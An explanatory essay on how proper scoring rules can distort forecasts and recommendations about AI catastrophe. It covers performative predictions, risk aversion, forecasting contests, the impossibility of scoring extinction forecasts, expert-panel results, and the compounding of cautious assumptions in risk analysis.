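When a decision maker asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its result, a proper score for the prediction can distort the recommendation. The expert scores best by recommending the action whose result is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that under the Brier score, an expert would recommend an action that is certain to turn out badly over the best action if the best action's outcome is uncertain.

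The same incentive can make an expert too cautious. Suppose a trial of a new AI system has a 5% chance of failure and large expected benefits, and the alternative is to cancel it. An honest prediction about the trial has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0475, while a prediction that a cancelled trial won't fail has a penalty of zero. To minimize the penalty, the expert recommends cancelling, however large the benefits are.

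Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the only schemes without this fault are those that give or sell the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the project to succeed and so recommends the best action. If the decision maker offers shares at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what a share is worth, and the number bought reveals the project's expected value. That value is all the expert has a positive incentive to reveal. If success and failure are the only possible outcomes, it also reveals the probability of failure, but if there are several outcomes, the expert has no particular reason to be honest about the probability of any one of them. The decision maker also shouldn't let experts bet against the project, since they could then profit from bad advice.

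Another approach is to ask for predictions about every available action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that strict incentives for honesty then require the decision maker to choose at random, with some chance of taking each action. For AI systems, that would mean occasionally releasing one despite forecasts of unacceptable risk.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead of randomizing. If two forecasters each receive their own score minus their rival's, steering the decision towards a predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither gains by it.

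### Forecasts that change the risk

The theory of proper scores assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy as stating this assumption explicitly. Warnings about AI are meant to prompt someone to reduce the danger, which would violate the assumption.

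*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief after taking the forecast's own effect into account. There may be several such forecasts. In the paper's example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate.

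When a forecast affects the risk it describes, a proper score usually rewards a dishonest report, even if only one honest report exists. Suppose the risk of an AI incident is 10% if the forecaster reports zero, and each percentage point of reported risk leads developers to cut the actual risk by half a percentage point. The honest report is 6.7%, because developers who read it will reduce the risk to 6.7%. But a forecaster scored by the Brier score minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 17.5%, which reduces the risk to 1.25%. The expected penalty falls from 0.062 to 0.039, although the report is 14 times the actual risk.

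The reason is that the score itself gives the forecaster a stake in the event. Anyone who has reported a low probability will get a much larger penalty if the event happens, and so gains by preventing it. If f is the probability of the event once people have read the report, and f′ is the rate at which it changes with the report, the best report satisfies

(r − f)w(r) = −f′ × [S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)].

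This is the formula for an outside benefit, with the right-hand side in place of b. Under the Brier score, even a small influence on the real risk can noticeably distort the report. If each reported percentage point cuts the real risk by 0.02 points, the best report for a rare event is about one percentage point above the real risk. Under the log score, the same influence produces a gap of about 0.014 points for a report of about 0.1%.

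When a warning increases the danger, for instance by prompting competitors to hurry, f′ is positive and the forecaster gains by reporting too little.

The forecaster in the example exaggerates to make the outcome predictable, and the warning makes people safer as a side effect. Readers who notice the exaggeration will respond less to the next warning.

No strictly proper rule fully removes the incentive to shade a forecast that can influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes each, the best forecast under the Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. For yes-or-no events, they construct proper rules that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as the evaluator likes, but these rules are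 impractical because they must penalize errors at some probabilities far more heavily than errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no such rules exist. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that discourage manipulation in a more specific model.

The developer of an AI forecaster can also train it to match the outcomes that follow its forecasts without rewarding it for influencing those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind converge on honest forecasts. With human forecasters, evaluators can fall back on asking for the probability of an incident if nobody acts.

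### Forecasters who dislike risk

A forecaster with no stake in the event may still shade the report to make the payment safer. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an analyst who is paid up to 100 according to the Brier score and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers to report 50%, which pays 75 either way, despite the lower average.

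Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%, so a risk-averse forecaster overstates small risks. A heavier penalty for missed disasters has the same effect. The payment is low after a disaster, so an extra dollar is worth more to the forecaster then. If it is worth k times as much as it would be without a disaster, the best report has k times the odds of the forecaster's belief. For example, suppose a forecaster has exponential utility (a standard model of risk aversion) and values a 50% chance of $100 the same as a certain $38. If the Brier score sets a payment of up to $100, this forecaster would report about 2.5% when they believe the risk is 1%.

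An evaluator who knows exactly how cautious a forecaster is can adjust the payments so that honest reporting is again the forecaster's best strategy. Liu and Saona derive all the rules that do this for exponential utility. No useful rule works for every degree of caution. Apart from special payments for reports of complete certainty, the only rules that work for all of them either make payments that don't depend on the report or pay a fixed bonus when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, so reported risks of 1% and 40% earn the same payment whatever the outcome.

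Random prizes avoid this limit. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* gives the forecaster a fixed prize if the forecast's error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. A smaller error raises the chance of winning, which even a very cautious forecaster wants to maximize. In the original experiments, people's reports under this rule were closer to the true probabilities than their reports under the ordinary Brier score.

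Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the exact probability that a computer had selected a red urn and then asked them to report it. All the students heard that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning $8. About 60 of them also saw how their chance of winning depended on the report and the outcome. They gave a false answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for 60 students who didn't see those figures.

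The difference came from probabilities other than 50%. Students who saw the figures shifted their reports towards the middle for 28.3% of these, compared with 5.8% in the other group. Attitudes to risk didn't predict who did this. Danz and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to improve their chances if the less likely outcome occurred, and that others couldn't combine the two chances correctly. A calculator that combined them reduced the false reports to 32.5%.

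The incentive to resist this temptation is weak. Someone who believes 1% and reports 11% raises the chance of a prize from 2% to 21% if the event occurs, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. Given that 1% belief, the overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point. The experiment tested no probability below 20%, so it doesn't show how people would report a 1% risk, but the same motives could inflate the reported risk many times over.

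*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule with asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy. According to a summary from their research centre, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarized rule produced systematically larger errors, even among people who were good with numbers. An evaluator who uses a proper score may do better by telling forecasters that honest reports give them the best expected score and providing the formula only on request, as Danz and colleagues did with their second group.

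The binarized rule also assumes that the prize is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes. That is doubtful for severe AI incidents. If a forecaster believes the risk is 1% but would value the prize only half as much after a disaster, they do best to report about 0.5%. A forecaster who expected to lose their job in the disaster might value the money more and report too high a probability.

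### Contests with one winner

Many forecasting contests add up proper scores and give a prize only to whoever comes first. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that this is the most popular way of choosing a winner, even though it can reward reports far from the forecaster's belief. A contestant wants the best chance of coming first, and the report that gives it may not be the one with the best expected score.

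Suppose 200 contestants all believe that an AI incident has a 1% chance of happening, and the best Brier score on that single question wins, with ties broken at random. If everyone reports 1%, each has a 0.5% chance of winning. Someone who reports 0.9% instead wins outright if the incident doesn't happen, which is 99% likely. The others have the same reason to go lower, so the reports fall towards zero. But once everyone else reports zero, a contestant who reports any higher number wins if the incident happens, and that 1% chance is twice what they would get by joining the tie. The contest thus rewards most contestants for reporting less than they believe and a few for reporting more, so the published forecasts would suggest disagreement even though everyone believes the same thing.

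*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) reports that contestants do shade their estimates. One contestant combined several models and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five and so win a prize.

The problem is worse in some contests than in others. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* finds that two contestants will report almost honestly if both think they could win and are uncertain enough about the result. Its argument applies best when there aren't too many questions, as in contests on world politics.

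Organizers can keep the single prize and remove the incentive to shade by awarding it through a lottery, though a poor forecaster will then sometimes win. If each contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with how far their Brier score beats the average of the others, the report with the best expected score also gives them the best chance of winning.

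## Can a forecast of a one-off catastrophe be scored at all?

The payment schemes described so far all assume that someone can settle the forecaster's score whatever happens. Nobody could do so after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might also prevent it.

### Nobody left to collect the penalty

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a probability p that AI will cause human extinction by some date. If it does, nobody charges the penalty S(r, 1), so the only part of the expected penalty that remains is

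(1 − p) S(r, 0).

If extinction occurs, nobody is left to score the forecast, so a forecaster can be penalized only if it doesn't occur. Under a strictly proper rule, the penalty in that case for reporting a probability r is S(r, 0), the integral of c w(c) from 0 to r, which rises with r. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at r = 0 unless the forecaster is certain of extinction. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 90% likely does best by reporting zero, as does one who thinks it is nearly impossible. A steeper weight w(c) doesn't help, because the heavy penalty for a low report would apply only after extinction.

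A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave most forecasters alive, though perhaps with no evaluator and little interest in their scores. If there is a chance s that the penalty would still matter to the forecaster afterwards, the expected penalty is spS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0). That is the weighted score from earlier with k = s, so the best report is

r = sp/(sp + 1 − p).

Let s be the probability that a forecast will be scored if the disaster happens. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 5.3% if s is one half and 1.1% if s is one tenth. An evaluator who knew s could make honest reporting the best strategy again by dividing the penalty for a disaster by s, but that is impossible when s is zero.

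Few real forecasters report zero, so they must care about something besides the score, such as their reputation or being useful. Those motives may well keep them honest, but then their honesty isn't due to the scoring rule.

One remedy is for a sceptic to pay a worried person $100 now, and for the worried person to repay a larger sum if no catastrophe has happened by an agreed date. Ignoring interest, a worried person who puts the risk at 10% gains on average if the repayment is under $111, and a sceptic who puts it at 1% gains on average if it is over $101, so both would accept a repayment of $105.

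An evaluator can do the same with any proper rule that has finite penalties. The forecaster pays S(r, 1) upfront and gets back S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) if the date passes without the event. The net cost is S(r, 1) after a catastrophe and S(r, 0) otherwise, so honest reporting still minimizes the forecaster's expected cost. With the Brier score scaled to $100, a report of 1% requires a deposit of $98.01 and earns a refund of $98.

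Over decades, however, a small difference in interest rates can matter more than a small risk. Suppose the evaluator adds 4% a year to the refund, but the forecaster could have earned 4.25% elsewhere. After 25 years, the refund is worth about 6% less to them than it should be. Higher reports require smaller deposits, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% does best by reporting 6.8%.

Delaying a penalty also weakens it. Discounted at 4% a year, a penalty due in 2100 counts for about an eighteenth of the same penalty today, so a forecaster's interests outside the scoring outweigh it more easily. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that forecasters who wait a long time for feedback make bolder forecasts driven by their theories.

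### Thousands of forecasts

Even if everyone survived and the answers came at once, rare events would reveal little about who was right. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.1%. One forecaster says 0.1% and a rival says 0.01%. The honest forecaster's expected advantage under the log score is

0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

per forecast. Adding up differences in log score gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcomes favour one forecaster over the other. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3, so it takes roughly 2,100 independent forecasts on average to reach one.

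Even 2,100 forecasts often aren't enough. They would include about two disasters on average, but the ratio passes 20 to 1 only if there are at least three, and the chance of that is 35%. There is also a 12% chance of no disasters, in which case the record favours the wrong forecaster by more than 6 to 1.

Asymmetric weights change which mistakes an evaluator makes with such a record, but they add no information. Each disaster favours the higher of two reports by the integral of (1 − c)w(c) between them, and each quiet case favours the lower by the integral of c w(c). Over a whole record, the higher report wins if the observed frequency of disasters exceeds

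∫ c w(c) dc / ∫ w(c) dc, for c between the two reports.

This is the average of the cut-offs between the two reports, weighted by w. If w falls more steeply, the average is lower, so fewer disasters are enough for the higher report to score better. The table applies this to 5,000 independent forecasts by two people, one who always reports 0.1% and one who always reports 0.01%.

| Weight | Disasters needed for 0.1% to win | Chance of the wrong winner if the truth is 0.1% | Chance of the wrong winner if the truth is 0.01% |
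|---|---|---|---|
| constant (Brier) | 3 | 12% | 1% |
| 1/c | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1/c² | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1/c³ | 1 | 0.7% | 39% |

An evaluator who fears underestimates may prefer the last row, even though it often rewards someone whose estimates are ten times too high. With a single question, the choice of weight doesn't affect the ranking. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the lower estimate scores better under every strictly proper rule.

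Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, arrive at much larger sample sizes in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better log score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks.

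Those figures apply when the two forecasters answer different questions, so that most of the noise comes from ordinary events they forecast equally well. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. An evaluator then needs only roughly 110,000 questions for the log score and 80,000 for the Brier score, or about 1,100 and 800 if every question concerns a risk below 1%. An evaluator could collect that many questions about rare events in general but not about AI catastrophes, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI catastrophes.

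### What forecasters have said

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was an early attempt to get careful estimates despite these obstacles. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions with deadlines as late as 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants could earn bonuses for combining persuasive arguments with accurate predictions of what others would say.

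The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Opinion also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If 3% is correct, it would take about 83 independent repetitions of the period, on average, for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1.

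Four months of discussion didn't close the gap either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

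The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the tournament's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of questions can also change estimates greatly. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested them.

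The institute now collects monthly forecasts from a standing panel of 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's newest catastrophe estimates come from the survey of May and June 2026, whose results for slow and rapid AI progress appeared earlier. When the question assumed no particular speed of progress, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2050, and a 5% chance by 2100.

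AI models give higher figures. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* reported a median of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 from four leading models, whose estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. But the benchmark can score only forecasts that resolve soon enough to check, so a good result on it is subject to the same doubt as a human track record.

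### Forecasts of AI progress were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's resolved questions, including three on AI benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. On all four, AI did better than most participants expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
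|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

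By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. For instance, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extrapolated existing trends.

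More recent AI forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panel members, had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that leading human and AI forecasters that summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

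### Does that mean they underestimate catastrophe?

The experts' answers suggest how much the error about progress should matter. The next table gives the panel's median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Deadline | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
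| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who held the median views and became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate by a factor of 3.3 for 2030, 2.5 for 2050 and 2 for 2100. These factors are rough because the medians in different columns may come from different people. The recent surprises therefore suggest that the estimates in the middle column were too low, but only by a limited amount. They don't show whether 10% is the right figure for a world of rapid progress. The panel's "rapid" scenario also describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both physical and mental work, and high benchmark scores don't guarantee that.

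Whether a catastrophe happens depends on more than what AI can do. Panel members disagreed, for example, about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections in time. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) concludes that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of AI forecasts, held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

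The tournament allows a more direct test because the same people made short-run forecasts and estimated long-run risks. If poor forecasters tended to underestimate catastrophe, the more accurate participants should have given higher risk estimates. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimated risk, none of them statistically significant. The test used only 38 resolved questions on mixed subjects, so it could easily have missed a real link, but so far short-run accuracy gives little support to either the worried or the sceptical.

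### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. An evaluator randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams, asks each team to predict the other's median forecast, and scores the predictions within days. If a team predicts r and the other team's median is m, the penalty might be (r − m)². The evaluator hopes that forecasters who can't communicate with the other team will find no better guide to m than their own best estimate of the truth.

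*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with verifiable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method can motivate careful work when forecasters have useful information to find, but it can't show that the method works when there is little such information.

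Forecasters score best by reporting the median they expect from the other team. Someone who believes the risk is 5%, but expects others to say 1%, does best by reporting 1%. Private evidence is lost because forecasters have no reason to use it unless the other team is likely to have it too. An asymmetric proper rule can penalize a report below the consensus more than one above it, but the best report is still the average of the medians the forecaster considers possible.

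A forecast can also persist just because everyone expects it. If all participants know that the last tournament's median was 0.38% and expect others to repeat it, nobody can improve their score by thinking harder. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock agree that the scoring method's logic fails unless organizers block such shortcuts. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower probabilities for every source of catastrophe. This isn't evidence that the risks are low, because those participants were good at predicting opinions, which may be wrong.

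Other peer-prediction methods are designed to protect minority views. Under the Bayesian truth serum, respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it proves more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that the risk exceeds 1%, and the average prediction was 20%. Each expert in that 30% earns ln(30/20), or 0.41 points, while each of the others loses 0.13. This gives even someone in the minority a reason to answer honestly, provided that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. But the points don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a group that is sincerely wrong earns as many as one that is right.

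Proxy scoring replaces the outcome with an estimate, such as the average forecast of a trusted panel. Under the Brier score, forecasters then do best by reporting the value they expect the proxy to take. That value matches their own belief only if they consider the proxy unbiased, so a forecaster who thinks the panel underestimates the risk can expect a better score by reporting a lower probability than they believe.

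The panel also answers some questions that are openly about opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 for when more than half of the panel's members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. An evaluator can check this outcome, but a forecaster who expected the panel to be slow to recognize such a system would give a later date than their own estimate of when it would exist.

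### Scoring the warnings

Evaluators can also score forecasts of events that would make a catastrophe more likely. These resolve sooner and leave people able to pay, so ordinary proper rules work. The difficulty is in connecting them to the catastrophe. If W is the warning event and C the catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(W) P(C given W) + P(not W) P(C given not W).

Scoring the forecast of W tests only P(W). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. An evaluator can soon find out whether models have those abilities, and can then score forecasts about them. A forecaster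 would get the same score whether they had put the epidemic risk given those abilities at 1.5% or 15%.

A warning event helps to decide between two views of catastrophe only if the people who hold them disagree about how likely the event is. If the worried give it a 40% chance and the sceptics 10%, the result favours the worried by 4 to 1 if it happens and the sceptics by 1.5 to 1 if it doesn't. As quoted in a comment on the tournament's announcement, the tournament found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI, so scores on those indicators will do little to settle the larger dispute.

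Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want forecasters to compete at finding better questions. They rate a proposed warning event by an "evidence ratio", which is the difference between the average risk estimates with and without the event, divided by the typical spread of opinion in each case. If forecasters' estimates of the catastrophe average 10% with the event and 2% without it, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in both cases, the ratio is 2. An irrelevant event, such as who wins the World Series, has a ratio near zero. The ratio measures how much forecasters think they would learn from the event, so a misleading warning can still have a high ratio.

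The panel's forecast of smaller AI disasters may be the most useful available. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major disaster of this kind by 2050 and, if one does happen by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035, so the forecast will be partly testable within a decade.

Precise definitions make such questions possible to score but can leave out what matters. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040, which the question defined by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak to mean much for policy. The panel also asked when a major government would restrict an AI release on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government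 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Forecasters have some of both for asteroid strikes, since astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They have neither for AI extinction, so their estimates are personal judgements, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an unexplained probability doesn't provide one.

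Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. These are plausible sources of bias, though they don't establish its size. Narayanan and Kapoor argue less convincingly that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range because the log score penalizes a missed event so severely. The best report is the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and reporting the mean isn't exaggeration.

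They do not object to forecasting AI milestones, where a forecaster can build up a relevant record, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede some of this. They expect forecasts to become less accurate the further ahead they reach, though still better than chance for dates as late as 2040, and they say nobody yet knows how fast accuracy will decline. They also want evaluators to be wary of scores based on other people's opinions, which they consider imperfect substitutes. They argue for continuing because the stakes are so large that even a modest improvement in forecasts one to five years ahead would be very valuable. They expect most of the benefit to come from people who update quickly on new evidence, and little from predictions about 2100.

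Another reply, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but the unreliability of forecasts doesn't establish it, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a view of the risk.

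How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk of existential catastrophe exceeds 0.1%, the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% both justify it. With a threshold of 5%, only the worried group's estimate does, and no score available today can settle which group is right.

Governments also need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and estimates of that change are harder to score than estimates of the risk itself. Alexander points out that ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead here. Catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments restrict AI simply because they restrict it when they see danger. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking teams to estimate the risk if a policy took effect immediately and if it didn't. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so an evaluator could score the teams only on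 how well they predicted each other's answers. The researchers warn that agreement between teams might reflect shared misconceptions.

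## Should caution go into the probability or into the decision that uses it?

Someone who fears underestimating a risk can report the probability they believe and have the decision maker set a low threshold for acting, or they can report a higher probability than they believe so that even a complacent reader takes precautions.

Under the cost-loss model, caution belongs in the decision. The probability threshold for acting already falls as the possible loss grows, so the estimate needs no extra allowance for severity. Defenders of deliberately high figures reply that honest estimates may leave the public underprotected, because decision makers ignore small numbers, risk models leave out failures that nobody has thought of, and developers have reason to understate the risk.

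### Caution that multiplies

Suppose an analyst calculates the risk of an AI-aided attack from three steps: a 2% chance that someone steals a powerful model this year, a 5% chance that the thief then attempts a major attack, and a 2% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.002%. If the analyst overstates each step fivefold to be safe, the figures become 10%, 25% and 10%. None of these looks outlandish, but their product is 0.25%, which is 125 times too high.

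Suppose the user of this figure can spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent a $10 billion loss. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. At the forecaster's actual estimate of 0.002%, the expected loss is only $200,000, so the precaution is a waste of money. At the inflated 0.25%, it looks like a bargain. But the threshold is already low because the loss is a thousand times the cost of the precaution, so a user who acts on the inflated figure counts the caution twice, in effect treating a $10 billion loss as one of $1.25 trillion. If the user also decides to be careful and acts at a fifth of the usual threshold, the two adjustments together have the same effect as multiplying the loss by 625. The forecaster and the user may both miss this, since each sees only their own adjustment.

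A more disciplined analyst would use the evidence to limit the overstatement at each step, choosing a value with a 5% chance of being too low. If that value is five times the median for each step, and the uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Figure reported | Multiple of the median | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 50% |
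| Mean | 4.2 | 20% |
| 95th percentile of the product | 16 | 5% |
| Product of three 95th percentiles | 125 | 0.2% |

Multiplying three 95th percentiles gives a figure above the 95th percentile of the product, because all three steps are unlikely to be near their worst at once. The honest report of an uncertain rate is its mean, and the multiplied figure here is 30 times the mean. Taking the 95th percentile once, at the end, exaggerates much less. For a lognormal belief, however wide, that percentile is at most 3.9 times the mean.

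In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) traced this kind of compounding at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reported a "plausible upper bound" for each chemical's cancer risk. Its analysts often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and in some estimates they also assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They relied on the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. Doubling each of five factors makes an estimate 32 times too high. For a dry-cleaning fluid, experts tried two values for each of three factors. Their risk estimates varied by a factor of 35,000, and the EPA's standard procedure would have produced one at the high end.

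These examples show that the assumptions leaned high, but not how far the final figures were from the truth, because the cancers in question were usually too few to detect. Some professionals also disputed the charge that risk experts are overcautious. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency argued that Congress may be wrong to make that charge.

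A regulator could still rank risks correctly if analysts exaggerated them all by the same factor, but analysts have more room to exaggerate risks that are more uncertain. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe that people arguing about air bags thought a twofold difference between estimates was large, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B in favour of A will cause more cancers. An AI regulator who relied on upper bounds could likewise prioritise a risk that nobody has measured over a larger, well-measured one, such as fraud.

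### How nuclear engineers changed their methods

British nuclear operators reached a similar view about combining cautious assumptions. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for people who write safety arguments for nuclear sites, warns that three inputs each set ten times too high will overstate a worker's radiation dose a thousandfold. One site installed an interlock to keep workers away from fuel on a ramp, but when staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

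That mistake was only embarrassing, but the Forum argues that excessive caution can also make a site more dangerous. Unnecessary safety equipment has to be inspected, which exposes the inspectors to radiation. An elaborate safety case can delay dismantling a hazardous building.

The Forum still recommends cautious assumptions for design basis analysis, which checks whether a plant can withstand a specified set of faults. For analyses that estimate probabilities, it recommends best estimates. It also has a rule against counting caution twice. If a demonstrably cautious calculation gives a dose of 19 millisieverts and the threshold is 20, the analyst should leave the figure at 19 rather than raise it above 20.

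None of this justifies an optimistic estimate. The guide describes an author who knew that a facility had had two fires in ten years. The author argued that the operators had fixed the causes and put the future rate at one fire in 10,000 years, which is 2,000 times lower than the recorded rate.

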